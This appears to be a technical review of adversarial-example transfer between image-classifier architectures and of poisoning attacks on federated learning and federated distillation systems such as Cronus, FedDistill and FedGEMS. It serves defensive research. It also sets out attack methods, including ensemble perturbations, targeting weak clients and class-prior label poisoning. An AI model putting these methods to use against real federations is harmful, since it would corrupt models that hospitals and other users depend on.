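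$$\Delta l = \epsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sgn}(g_{A,i})\, g_{V,i} \;\le\; \epsilon \sum_i |g_{V,i}|$$

Suppose the victim's gradient $g_V$ is 3, 2 and −1 at three pixels, and the attacker's gradient is positive at all three. The attack raises the victim's error by $4\epsilon$, compared with $6\epsilon$ if the attacker had the victim's own model. The attacker changes one pixel in the wrong direction, but that pixel affects the victim's error least. A different architecture protects the victim only if it gives the two models' gradients opposite signs at the pixels that affect the victim's error most.

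Demontis and colleagues tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s, with separate sets of 5,900 images for the attacker's and the victim's models. The better the two models' gradients aligned, the closer a transferred attack came to the success of a direct one. They also attacked random forests, which classify by the votes of many decision trees and have no gradients. Small perturbations made on most of the other models still fooled the forests. One tree, for example, checked whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests resisted attacks much better in Android malware detection, where the attack changed only a few features of each app and so left many of the trees unaffected. The protection from even a very different architecture may therefore depend on the task.

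### Convolutional networks and transformers

The most detailed recent measurements come from Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*. They collected 36 image classifiers, each in a normally trained and an adversarially trained version, and made adversarial examples on small models from four families to use against eight larger ones. Each pixel could change by up to 16 out of 255, twice the limit in the federated experiments described earlier. The attack, momentum integrated gradients (MIG), was designed to transfer between architectures. Where PGD takes the gradient at the image itself, MIG averages gradients over $s = 20$ copies of the image that brighten gradually from black:

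$$IG_i = x_i \cdot \frac{1}{s} \sum_{k=1}^{s} \frac{\partial f\left(\tfrac{k}{s}x\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

It then combines this average with those from earlier steps and uses the result to adjust each pixel. Awad and colleagues report that PGD transfers much less well between convolutional networks and transformers, so a defender who tests only with PGD will overestimate the protection from a different architecture.

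The table groups their results by family and gives the victims' average accuracy in per cent.

| Attacker's model → victim's model | Both trained normally | Both adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional → convolutional | 27 | 9 |
| Transformer → convolutional | 41 | 24 |
| Transformer → transformer | 34 | 7 |
| Convolutional → transformer | 52 | 19 |
| No attack, convolutional victim | 77 | 64 |
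| No attack, transformer victim | 84 | 68 |

Among normally trained models, victims were 14 to 18 points more accurate under attack when the attacker's model came from the other family than from their own. Convolutional victims still lost almost half their accuracy to attacks from a transformer. The figures for attacks between transformers come from a single pair, a tiny model and a larger one of the same design. Awad and colleagues also used ready-made weights for the normally trained models, so the victims may differ in training as well as architecture.

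Their adversarially trained convolutional networks allow a cleaner comparison, because they were all trained in nearly the same way. ResNet152's accuracy was 8.0 per cent under an attack made with a DenseNet, 8.3 per cent with an EfficientNet and 8.0 per cent with a MobileNet. The choice of convolutional design seems to have made almost no difference, although accuracies this low leave little room for one to appear. FedMD's ten test clients were also all convolutional, so they might gain very little protection from their different designs.

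The right-hand column is also bad news for federated adversarial training. Adversarially trained victims had an average accuracy of 48 per cent when the attacker's model had normal training, but only 13 per cent when it was also adversarially trained. If all clients train adversarially, every insider has the kind of model that makes the stronger attacks. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training teaches models to rely on shapes, such as an ostrich's head and legs, while normal training favours textures, such as feathers, and that different architectures recognise the same shapes. However, they trained their models against changes of only 2 per pixel and attacked with changes of 16. Federated clients should do better if the attacks they face stay within the limit they trained for.

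Other recent studies find substantial transfer. *NAT* (2025) tests an attack that disrupts individual neurons on 41 image classifiers. Adversarial examples made on VGG16, an old convolutional network, fooled seven transformers 25 per cent of the time at the first attempt and 53.5 per cent with 40 attempts, and a spammer can easily send 40 versions of a message. In medical imaging, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports transfer rates of 91 to 93 per cent for transformers and 72 to 82 per cent for convolutional networks. A group of hospitals that each chose a different vision transformer might therefore have less protection than the variety of models suggests.

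### Attacks made on several architectures at once

An attacker who does not know the victim's architecture can make an adversarial example that fools several at once. It trains $K$ models and looks for a perturbation that raises their combined error:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} L(\theta_k, x + \delta, y)$$

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an early attack of this kind. The attack's inventors proposed it because targeted examples, meant to produce one particular wrong label, transferred much less well than examples meant to produce any error. The two types are the same for a spam filter, because it has only two labels.

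A simple calculation shows why combining models helps. Suppose that all gradients have the same length and that every pair of models, including the victim and any of the attacker's, has a cosine of $c$. The attacker's averaged gradient then has a cosine with the victim's gradient of

$$\cos\varphi_K = c\,\sqrt{\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,c}}$$

With $c = 0.3$, an attacker using one model can do 30 per cent of the damage of a direct attack. Using four models raises this to 44 per cent and ten to 49 per cent, because features specific to individual models partly cancel out, leaving those they share with the victim. Adding more models brings the figure closer to $\sqrt{0.3}$, or 55 per cent, but not beyond it, so differences between architectures still protect the victim to some extent.

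An insider can build adversarial examples on several different models without seeing anyone else's. In FedMD, for example, it could train a transformer and several convolutional networks on its own computer to reproduce the group's average scores, then use all of them to build the examples. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) cites several later ensemble attacks. The title of one from 2024, "Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability", suggests that attackers benefit from diverse models too.

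### Training models to fail differently

If independently trained models share weaknesses, defenders can try to train the models to have different ones. Researchers have developed several ways to do this for ensembles, where one owner trains all the models and combines their predictions.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) introduces adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which adds a term to the training objective that rewards the models in an ensemble for assigning different probabilities to the wrong labels. If three models are shown a cat, all should put most of their probability on "cat", but one should put the rest on "dog", another on "truck" and the third on "ship". A perturbation that makes one model mistake the cat for a dog should then have less effect on the others.

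*DVERGE* (2020) works on the models' internal features. As *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) sets out, training takes an image $x_s$, say of a dog, and another image $x$, say of a cat. It perturbs the dog slightly until model $j$ computes almost the same features for it as for the cat, and then trains every other model $i$ to call the result a dog:

$$\min_{h^i} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j \neq i} \ell\big(h^i(\tilde{x}(h^j, x, x_s)),\, y_s\big)\Big]$$

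Here $\tilde{x}$ is the perturbed dog image, $y_s$ is its correct label and $\ell$ is the classification error. Each model thus learns to correctly classify the examples that fool the other models.

*TRS* (2021) trains models to have different gradients and to be smooth, meaning that their gradients change little between nearby inputs. Smoothness matters because two models' gradients could differ at the original image and still be similar a short distance away, where the attack ends up.

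Stronger attacks later exposed weaknesses in all of these defences. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that ADP's inventors tested it with several standard attacks, and that other researchers then found it less robust by running attacks for more steps. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tests ADP, DVERGE and TRS on ensembles of three small ResNets that pick one member at random for each prediction. Adversarial examples made on one member seldom fooled the others, as intended. But ARC, an attack that uses all three members and accounts for the random choice, did more damage than adaptive PGD, an existing attack on randomised models. The difference was large for DVERGE and TRS. Because these ensembles picked members at random, the result does not show that those two defences fail when an ensemble averages its members' predictions.

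Random selection is the closer analogy to a federation, though, because an attacker who sends an input to a randomly chosen client faces only that client's model. The ARC result also means that one perturbation may fool several models even if perturbations transfer poorly between each pair. But ARC needs every member's parameters, which an insider would rarely have if clients keep their models private.

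Clients with private models would also struggle to use these defences. DVERGE needs access to the other models' internal features, and TRS needs their gradients. ADP needs only predictions, which FedMD's clients already exchange, but it pushes the models' scores for the wrong classes apart, while FedMD trains clients to match the group's average scores for every class. FedMD's training may therefore make different architectures more alike in a way that helps adversarial examples transfer, though nobody seems to have measured this.

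### The missing federated experiment

No published federated experiment seems to vary the clients' architecture while keeping their data and training the same. Xiong and colleagues write that their attack works regardless of the structure of the victim's model, but in each of their experiments all clients trained the same network. Because an attacker may not know which architecture the federation uses, Li and colleagues also tried substitute models with a different architecture from the target, and they report similar trends. But their clients all shared one model, so those tests varied only the attacker's architecture.

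A proper test would compare ten different architectures with ten copies of one architecture that start from different random parameters, using the same data and the same exchange of predictions. The copies are needed as a baseline because adversarial examples don't always transfer even between identical architectures. When Li and colleagues trained two small networks of the same design by federated averaging, adversarial examples transferred from one to the other at a rate of only 76 per cent. Without the baseline, a researcher who measured the same rate between different architectures could wrongly attribute the 24 per cent that failed to transfer to the difference in architecture.

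### Ten clients and one adversarial example

Even if different architectures make clients fail on different inputs, whether this adds protection depends on how many clients the attacker needs to fool. Suppose an adversarial example fools each of ten clients with probability 0.3. If the clients fail independently, the chance that it fools at least one is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 0.97, and the chance that it fools a majority (six or more) is about 0.05. If they always fail together, both probabilities are 0.3.

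| How the clients fail | At least one | At least six | Average number fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.97 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Partly together | 0.84 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Always together | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3 |

Diversity helps against an attacker who must fool most of the clients, for instance to sway a majority vote among hospitals. But it benefits an attacker who needs to fool only one client, no matter which, such as a criminal looking for an employee whose filter lets a message through. An attacker who earns money for each client fooled does equally well in all three cases.

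The middle case is probably the most realistic, since different models share some features but not all. It assumes that one adversarial example in five exploits a widely shared feature and fools each client with probability 0.9, while the rest fool each client with probability 0.15. The attacker then has much of the advantage of both extremes, fooling a majority of clients four times as often as with independent failures and at least one client nearly three times as often as with identical failures.

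Different architectures can also make each client harder to fool, but the effect would have to be very large to stop an attacker who needs to fool only one. With ten clients and independent failures, the probability of fooling each client would have to fall from 0.3 to about 0.035 to bring the chance of fooling at least one down to 0.3.

The calculation applies better to an outsider than to an insider. Under FedAvg, all clients share the same model, so an insider can test examples on its own copy and send only those that fool it, and each of these will fool everyone else's. Any difference between the models therefore improves protection against an insider, even one who needs only one victim.

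### The weakest client

An attacker who needs only one client will look for the easiest target, which may be a cheap device with a small model. In Awad and colleagues' tests of adversarially trained models, a direct attack that changed each pixel by up to 2 reduced the accuracy of MobileNetV3-Small (2.6 million parameters) from 57 to 27 per cent and that of EfficientNet-B7 (67 million) from 69 to 41 per cent. The small model kept 48 per cent of its accuracy and the large one 60 per cent. Size wasn't the only factor, as the largest transformer kept a slightly smaller share of its accuracy than a transformer less than a third its size.

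Demontis and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found simpler models less vulnerable than complex ones of the same type. But their simple and complex neural networks had the same number of neurons and differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training. That penalty makes the model's error less sensitive to small changes in the input. A phone can apply it with almost no extra computation, so a small model need not be especially vulnerable.

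Adversarial examples made on small models can also fool much larger ones. Awad and colleagues made all their attacks on small models. One attack, made on an adversarially trained MobileNetV2 with 3.5 million parameters, cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with 119 million parameters from 66 to 12 per cent. In a federation, a client with a cheap phone may therefore be able to attack clients with powerful servers.

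Submodel training creates a more direct risk for weak clients. HeteroFL's smaller models are slices of its larger ones, so an insider with a powerful device can extract the small model from the larger one it holds and attack it directly, without relying on transfer. An insider with a weak device holds only part of the larger model, so it still depends on transfer to attack that model.

Weak devices may also lack the resources for adversarial training. *FedProphet* (2024) tries to reduce this problem with a version that needs less memory. A phone with its own small architecture can't copy robust parameters from stronger devices, as pFedDef's weak clients can, so it would have to do its own adversarial training or learn robustness from the predictions that others share.

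## Sharing predictions instead of parameters, and what it does to poisoning

A malicious client can mislead clients that learn from its predictions, but false predictions usually do much less damage than false parameters. Under FedAvg, a single malicious client can set the shared model to whatever it likes, while some federations that share predictions have kept most of their accuracy even when almost half of their clients were malicious. Clients with unrelated architectures have to share something other than parameters, so protection that comes from what they share is easily mistaken for an effect of their diversity.

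### What unrelated networks have in common

*Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) uses five different networks for the same task, sorting shoppers into 100 classes from 600 features of their purchases. The smallest connects the 600 inputs directly to the 100 outputs and has 60,100 parameters. Another adds a hidden layer of 1,024 units and has 717,924 parameters. A server cannot average these two lists of parameters entry by entry because their lengths differ. Cutting the longer list down wouldn't help, because its first entries describe connections to hidden units that the smaller network doesn't have.

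However, both networks produce 100 probabilities for each shopper, and the seventeenth refers to the same class in both. *Convergence Theory of Knowledge Distillation in Asynchronous P2P Gossip Learning Network* (2026) notes that classifiers share the class simplex even when their parameter lists have different lengths. The simplex is the set of all lists of non-negative numbers, one per class, that add up to 1. The average of several such lists is also in the simplex, so a server can combine the predictions of any mixture of networks, or of a network and a decision tree.

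### A round of federated distillation

Chang and colleagues' system, Cronus, follows the same cycle as FedMD with a few changes. It needs a public dataset but no labels for it, and in each experiment the dataset had 10,000 examples. Every client starts by training alone on its private data, for 50 passes in three of the four experiments. It then runs its model on the public examples and turns the raw scores $z_c$ for each example into probabilities with the softmax function:

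$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The client sends its list of probabilities for each example to the server, which combines all the clients' lists for that example into a single list $\bar y(x)$ and sends it back.

The clients now use the combined predictions as labels. Suppose three clients give an image a 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 probability of being a cat. With a plain average, every client then trains its model to answer "cat" with probability 0.7. To do this, it lowers the cross-entropy between the combined prediction and its own prediction $h(x)$:

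$$L(x) = -\sum_c \bar y_c(x) \log h_c(x)$$

As in FedMD, each client also trains on its private data in every round, and malicious clients can influence its model only through the combined predictions.

FedMD's clients skip the softmax and send raw scores. Li and Wang write that they expect little difference if clients send probabilities instead. They may well be right about accuracy when every client is honest, but the choice matters for poisoning because raw scores have no upper limit.

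Honest clients can also send bad predictions. *Who to Trust?* (Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues, 2025) points out that a client's predictions are unreliable for classes missing from its own data, so giving every client equal weight corrupts the labels. It proposes giving less weight to clients whose data contain little that resembles the example being labeled.

### How Cronus filters predictions

Cronus replaces the plain average with robust aggregation, using a filter that Diakonikolas and colleagues developed to estimate the mean of corrupted data. The idea is that attackers who want to move an average must shift their messages in roughly the same direction, which makes the messages as a whole unusually spread out in that direction.

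For each public example, the server computes the mean $\bar Y$ of the clients' predictions $Y_i$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the predictions vary in every direction. It finds the direction $v$ with the largest variance, $v^{\top} \Sigma v$. It then scores each client by its distance from the mean along that direction:

$$s_i = \left| v^{\top} (Y_i - \bar Y) \right|$$

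The server removes the clients with the highest scores, recomputes the mean and covariance from the rest, and repeats.

In an example with eight clients classifying a picture as cat, dog or ship, three of the six honest clients send (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the other three send (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and two attackers send (0, 0, 1). The plain average gives "ship" a probability of 0.33, though no honest client put it above 0.1. The predictions vary most along the line between the honest group and the attackers. On that line, the attackers are about three times as far from the mean as the honest clients, because honest clients outnumber them three to one. If the server removes one client per pass, two passes remove both attackers, and the average returns to (0.65, 0.25, 0.10).

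Attackers are harder to filter out when they are nearly as numerous as honest clients. With 15 attackers in one tight group and 16 honest clients in another, the mean lies almost halfway between the groups, and the attackers are only 7 per cent further from it than the honest clients are. An honest client with a slightly unusual prediction can then be further from the mean than an attacker.

The published algorithm chooses its cut-off at random and stops once the largest variance is 9 or less. As written, it would never remove a valid prediction, because no set of probability lists can have a variance above 0.5 in any direction. Chang and colleagues' experiments used a simpler version, which makes two passes and removes a fraction $\epsilon/2$ of the predictions each time, where $\epsilon$ is the share of malicious clients. The server must therefore know or guess that share. The mathematical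 guarantee applies to the original version and does not automatically extend to the simpler one.

### Why short vectors are easier to protect

If an attacker can shift every number in an aggregated message by 0.01 without being noticed, the total shift in a message of $d$ numbers has length $0.01\sqrt d$. That is about 0.03 for the ten class probabilities of a CIFAR-10 image and 8.5 for a network with 717,924 parameters. The error bounds that Chang and colleagues list for the median, Krum and the related rule Bulyan all contain the same $\sqrt d$ factor. The bound for the median is proportional to $\sigma \epsilon \sqrt d$, where $\sigma$ measures how much honest messages vary in each coordinate.

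Such small shifts can add up when a federation takes the median of each parameter. If 15 attackers send enormous values for every parameter and 16 clients are honest, the middle of the 31 values is always the largest honest one. Each parameter stays within the honest range, but all of them move to its upper edge at once. If the honest values follow a bell curve, that edge is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above their mean. In Chang and colleagues' tests, this attack cut a median-based federation's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.1 to 15.1 per cent.

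The filter's error bound is proportional to $\sigma\sqrt\epsilon$ and does not contain $d$, so in principle a server could use the filter on parameters too. But the computation grows with $d^3$, which is 1,000 for ten probabilities and nearly $4 \times 10^{17}$ for the parameters of the larger shopping network. The number of clients needed for the guarantee grows in proportion to $(d/\epsilon)\log d$. Chang and colleagues calculate that sharing parameters would take over 100,000 times as many clients as sharing predictions.

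Even when clients share predictions, the guarantee may not cover every experiment. The shopping task has 100 classes, and 15 of its 31 clients are malicious. For that many classes and that proportion of malicious clients, the formula requires about 950 clients if the unstated constant is near 1. The robustness that Chang and colleagues measured with 31 clients may therefore have other causes.

A client's whole message can still be long. For the shopping data, each client sends 100 probabilities for each of 10,000 public examples, or a million numbers, more than the network's parameter count. The server filters each list of 100 probabilities separately, and training averages the resulting errors over the examples, so they don't accumulate as errors in a million connected parameters can.

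### Accuracy under attack

Chang and colleagues compared Cronus with federations that share parameters and combine them by different rules. They tested each rule with almost as many malicious clients as it can theoretically withstand, except FedAvg, which can't withstand any and was tested with one. The malicious clients flipped labels, sent enormous vectors or shifted every coordinate slightly. They also tried a decoy attack, in which one client sends an enormous vector and another sends the mean of that vector and the honest messages. This works against rules that favor the message closest to the overall mean.

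The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with 16 honest clients throughout. Bulyan uses Krum to choose a set of messages and then, for each parameter, averages the values closest to the median.

| Shared message and rule | Malicious clients | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, mean (FedAvg) | 1 | 88.4 | 11.3 |
| Parameters, median | 15 | 89.1 | 15.1 |
| Parameters, Krum | 13 | 84.5 | 18.0 |
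| Parameters, Bulyan | 4 | 89.0 | 75.6 |
| Predictions, Cronus | 15 | 80.1 | 78.0 |

One malicious client reduced FedAvg's accuracy almost to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Fifteen malicious clients lowered Cronus's accuracy by 2.1 points. (One passage of the paper gives this loss as 4.8 per cent, which does not match its table of results.) On the other three datasets, Cronus lost 1.3 to 1.6 points.

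When nobody attacked, Cronus was less accurate than FedAvg by 8.3 points on CIFAR-10, 4.8 on SVHN, 3.7 on the shopping data and 1.5 on MNIST. Clients still did much better with Cronus than by training alone, which gave only 66.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. On the CIFAR-10 figures, FedAvg has the higher average accuracy across runs with and without attackers, as long as attackers join fewer than about one run in nine.

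Sharing predictions does not always reduce accuracy. In *FedGEMS*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained 16 clients with identical networks on CIFAR-10, and Cronus reached 57.7 per cent accuracy against 53.3 for FedAvg. Their public dataset was as large as all the private data together, compared with a quarter of that size in Chang and colleagues' test. Any loss of accuracy may therefore depend on how much public data the clients can use to learn from each other.

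Bulyan compares better with Cronus than FedAvg does when there are few attackers. On CIFAR-10 with four malicious clients, its accuracy was 2.4 points lower than Cronus's under the strongest attack and 8.9 points higher with no attack. On MNIST, it was slightly more accurate than Cronus under attack, at 94.1 per cent to 93.7. But on SVHN, small shifts in the parameters cut Bulyan's accuracy from 94.5 to 15.5 per cent.

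Cronus differs from the other systems in both the messages clients send and the filter applied to them, so these tests cannot show how much each contributes. Separating the two would require testing a federation that shares predictions and averages them without filtering.

### How far false predictions can move a model

*On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) tests such a system, called FedDistill. In each round, the server sends its model to all clients, which train it on their private data and return probabilities for the public examples. The server averages these probabilities and trains a model on the averages. The paper also derives a limit on how much a fraction $\alpha$ of Byzantine clients can disturb this training.

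For a public example $x$, let $\bar y_H$ be the average prediction of the honest clients and $\bar y_B$ that of the Byzantine ones. The server trains on the average of all of them:

$$\bar y = (1-\alpha)\,\bar y_H + \alpha\, \bar y_B$$

It should train on $\bar y_H$, so the error in its label is $\bar y - \bar y_H = \alpha(\bar y_B - \bar y_H)$.

With cross-entropy and softmax, the gradient that the server follows is

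$$\nabla_w L = J^{\top}\left(h(x,w) - \bar y\right)$$

where $w$ stands for the server's parameters, $h$ is its prediction, and $J$ contains the derivatives of its raw scores with respect to the parameters. The label enters this formula only through a subtraction, so an error in the label changes the gradient in proportion. If $C$ is the largest factor by which $J^{\top}$ can stretch a vector, then

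$$\left\lVert \nabla_w L(\bar y_H) - \nabla_w L(\bar y) \right\rVert \;\le\; C\alpha \left\lVert \bar y_H - \bar y_B \right\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt 2\, C\alpha$$

The last step uses the maximum distance between two points in the simplex. Two lists of probabilities are furthest apart when each puts all its probability on a different class, as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) do, so the maximum distance is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt 2$.

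One Byzantine client out of 20 can thus change the gradient by at most $0.07C$, and nine out of 20 can change it by at most $0.64C$. FedAvg and FedMD have no such limit, because an attacker can send arbitrarily large parameters or raw scores.

If the server trains until its gradient on the poisoned labels is zero, the gradient on the honest labels is at most $\sqrt 2\,C\alpha$. Its model is then close to a point where training on honest labels could have stopped, but this doesn't guarantee that the model is accurate. The constant $C$ depends on the network and the data, and Roux and colleagues give no value for it.

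A limited shift can also be enough to change a label. Suppose the honest clients give the correct class a probability of $p$ and some wrong class $q$, and all the Byzantine clients put everything on the wrong one. The wrong class wins if

$$p - q < \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

If one client in 20 is an attacker, this can happen only if the honest clients' lead is below about 0.05. It can happen even with a lead of 0.8 if nine in 20 are attackers.

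Roux and colleagues compared FedAvg and FedDistill under simple attacks, with 20 clients, ten communication rounds and data divided evenly at random. Against FedAvg, the Byzantine clients sent random noise instead of parameters. Against FedDistill, they agreed on one random class for each public image and gave it a probability of 1. On CINIC-10, a larger collection of images in the same classes as CIFAR-10, FedAvg collapsed with two Byzantine clients. With nine, FedDistill's accuracy fell only from 80.2 to 76.9 per cent on CINIC-10 and from 87.7 to 84.6 per cent on CIFAR-10.

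The inequality above means that the nine attackers must have changed the labels of many images. The damage was probably small because random labels follow no pattern, so the server's network cannot easily learn the errors. Attackers do far more harm when they tailor their attacks to shared predictions and choose the wrong classes more carefully.

The comparison also somewhat favors FedDistill. FedAvg's server accepted updates of any size. Shortening updates that exceed a set length would also limit each client's influence on the parameters, but neither Roux and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues tested this. FedDistill's server also restarted its model from scratch in every round, because accuracy suffered otherwise, so damage from one round may have had less chance to build up.

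In the same test, Cronus's filter did about as well as the plain average when nine of 20 clients sent random labels. The filter gave 76.6 per cent on CINIC-10 and 84.7 on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.9 and 84.6 for the average. The geometric median, which picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the predictions, did slightly better, with 79.3 and 85.4. Sharing probabilities therefore provided most of the protection against random labels, even without robust aggregation, though the filter did help against the tailored attacks.

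Servers can't always use the same robust rules for predictions as for parameters. Roux and colleagues describe three clients that send (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1). Taking the median for each class gives (0.7, 0.1, 0.1), which adds up to 0.9 instead of 1. *FedEMA-Distill* (Reguieg, El Kamili and Sabir, 2026) avoids this problem because its clients send raw scores, which don't need to add up to a fixed total. It reports that taking the median or trimmed mean of each score steadies training with up to 10 to 20 per cent Byzantine clients. *SVAFD* (2025) adds a secure aggregation protocol to four existing federated distillation designs and reports that it helps them withstand eight poisoning attacks.

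### Protection without different architectures

Chang and colleagues present Cronus as a system for clients with different architectures, but they tested attacks on it only when all clients used the same one. For example, every client used a small convolutional network for SVHN and a DenseNet for CIFAR-10. The federation lost only about two points of accuracy when nearly half its clients were malicious, but architectural diversity cannot have contributed to that robustness.

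They did mix architectures in a separate experiment on the shopping data, but without attackers. Sixteen clients divided among four networks had an average accuracy of 89.3 per cent, while 16 clients with identical networks had between 88.4 and 89.6, depending on the network. Adding four clients with the smallest network barely changed the others' accuracy. The clients with the smallest network benefited most, reaching 78.1 per cent in the mixed group compared with 70.1 when they trained only with each other. Clients can evidently learn from others with different networks, but the experiment did not test whether mixing networks makes poisoning harder.

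The clients in Roux and colleagues' experiments were even more alike. Each client started every round from a copy of the server's model, so they all shared an architecture and differed only in what they had learned from their private data during that round. Their protection therefore can't come from different architectures and can hardly come from different parameters.

The bounds don't improve when clients use different models, either. The $\sqrt 2\, C\alpha$ bound applies to any clients that send probabilities, whatever networks they use, and the bounds for robust aggregation get worse as $\sigma$, the disagreement among honest clients, grows. Chang and colleagues attribute part of Cronus's robustness to honest models agreeing more on predictions than on parameters. Clients with different architectures would, if anything, agree less on predictions than clients that share one.

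Different architectures may still help indirectly by forcing a federation to share predictions, but a federation with identical networks can choose to share them too. Diversity might also add some protection directly, for example if some networks learn false labels less readily than others, but neither study tested that. A test would need to compare a mixed federation with a uniform one, where both share predictions and combine them in the same way.

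### Poisoned clients in FedGEMS

Cheng and colleagues attacked federations whose clients used different architectures. In their main poisoning test, 16 clients trained small ResNets of 11 to 17 layers on a skewed split of CIFAR-10. One client per round sent either an enormous vector or small shifts, while the decoy attack used two clients.

FedGEMS adds a larger network on the server and a labeled public dataset. For each public image, the server first checks its own prediction against the label. If the prediction is right, the server learns from the label and ignores the clients. If it is wrong but was right earlier in training, the server learns from the label and its own saved prediction. The server uses the clients' predictions only for the remaining images, and it discards any that are wrong. A malicious client therefore has to predict the correct class to have any influence.

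An appendix gives results for clients with identical networks. The table shows the clients' average accuracy (%) in both tests. DS-FL is a version of federated distillation that sharpens the averaged predictions.

| System | Clients' networks | No attack | Enormous vector | Small shifts | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedMD | Different | 51.1 | 16.1 | 16.2 | 22.5 |
| FedMD | Identical | 67.5 | 33.3 | 44.0 | 32.7 |
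| DS-FL | Different | 43.8 | 37.9 | 23.4 | 23.3 |
| DS-FL | Identical | 60.4 | 46.6 | 44.7 | 45.2 |
| Cronus | Different | 53.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 53.7 |
| Cronus | Identical | 66.0 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| FedGEMS | Different | 84.2 | 82.6 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| FedGEMS | Identical | 81.1 | 80.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |

FedMD lost more than half its accuracy to one or two malicious clients even when the clients had different architectures. Cronus and FedGEMS lost almost no accuracy, whether the clients' architectures were the same or different. How the server combined the predictions mattered much more than whether the architectures differed.

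However, the two tests differ in more than whether the clients' networks were identical. The test with identical networks had eight clients instead of 16, so one malicious client made up an eighth of the federation rather than a sixteenth. It also used a smaller network on FedGEMS's server and divided the data evenly. Because of these differences, we can't tell from the table whether different architectures made poisoning easier or harder.

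The enormous vector lowers FedMD's accuracy by almost the same amount in both settings, 35.0 percentage points with different networks and 34.3 with identical ones. Cheng and colleagues report these losses as 68.44 per cent and 34.26 per cent, but the first figure is a share of the original accuracy and the second is in percentage points.

The results for small shifts are hard to trust. The formula Cheng and colleagues published for the size of the shifts gives about zero when one client in 16 is malicious, so the attacker would send the honest average. That could not have cut FedMD's accuracy from 51.1 to 16.2 per cent, so the attack they ran presumably differed from the one they describe.

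FedGEMS owes much of its robustness to the labels on its public data. Its server reached 84.0 per cent accuracy by training on those data alone. Adding the clients' predictions raised this only to 88.0 per cent, so the server had little to lose from poisoned predictions. When Cheng and colleagues kept the large server network but averaged all the clients' predictions without checking them, the enormous vector attack cut the server's accuracy from 87.1 to 55.9 per cent. Hospitals that lack a large, correctly labelled public dataset could not expect the same protection.

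The test with identical networks included FedDF, whose clients share both predictions and parameters. Its clients' accuracy fell from 64.8 per cent to between 14.0 and 25.8 per cent, not much better than FedAvg's 9.5 to 14.4 per cent. Sharing predictions as well therefore gave little protection while malicious clients could still send parameters.

Adding malicious clients to Chang and colleagues' shopping experiment would be enough to properly test the effect of architecture on poisoning, but nobody seems to have done so. The experiment already has 16 clients with different networks and matching groups with identical ones, all using the same public data and the same filter.

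## Attacks designed for shared predictions and prototypes

Random labels and enormous vectors are crude ways to attack a federation that shares predictions. Roux and colleagues designed two better attacks, in which malicious clients send only valid probabilities but carefully choose which wrong class to predict. When nine of the 20 clients in their test federation were malicious, random labels lowered accuracy on CINIC-10 by about three points, while the stronger of the new attacks lowered it by 34.

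### Choosing the most damaging wrong class

Both attacks start from the honest clients' average prediction $\bar y_H$ for a public image. The malicious clients, who make up a share $\alpha$ of the federation, agree on one list of probabilities $\bar y_B$ and all send it. In the loss maximisation attack, they choose the list that makes the overall average fit the honest one as badly as possible:

$$\max_{\bar y_B} \; \mathcal L\big((1-\alpha)\,\bar y_H + \alpha\,\bar y_B,\; \bar y_H\big)$$

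For the usual loss functions, the solution is to give a probability of 1 to the class that honest clients find least likely. The class prior attack instead uses general knowledge about the classes to vote for the one least similar to the honest clients' top choice, regardless of how likely that class is for the image.

Take a photograph of a cat on the deck of a boat, with cat, dog and ship as the only classes. The loss maximisation attack votes for "dog", because nothing in this picture suggests a dog. The class prior attack votes for "ship", because cats generally look less like ships than like dogs. With nine attackers and 11 honest clients, the averages are:

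| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest clients only | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| With loss maximisation | 0.385 | 0.505 | 0.11 |
| With class prior | 0.385 | 0.055 | 0.56 |

Either attack changes the label that the server learns from.

To measure similarity between classes, Roux and colleagues ran a pretrained model on the public dataset $D$ and computed the covariance of its predictions $Y(x)$ around their mean $\bar Y$:

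$$C = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \big(Y(x) - \bar Y\big)\big(Y(x) - \bar Y\big)^{\top}$$

The entry for cat and dog is relatively high if images that look somewhat like cats to the model also tend to look somewhat like dogs. For each image, the attackers find the row for the honest clients' top class and vote for the class with the lowest entry.

On CINIC-10, the federation's accuracy was 80.2 per cent without an attack, 76.9 per cent under random labels, 54.6 per cent under loss maximisation and 45.9 per cent under the class prior attack. On CIFAR-10, loss maximisation reduced accuracy from 87.7 per cent to 73.4 per cent, and the class prior attack reduced it to 68.4 per cent. The limit on how far false predictions can move the server's gradient is the same for all of these attacks, so it cannot be used to predict which will do the most harm.

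The attackers had the same number of votes in each case, and they all voted for the same class on any given image. The results probably differ because the new attacks give the server's network a rule it can learn, while random labels don't. The class prior attack pushes every image that honest clients call a cat towards the same wrong class, and the network can learn "cats are ships" as easily as any other rule.

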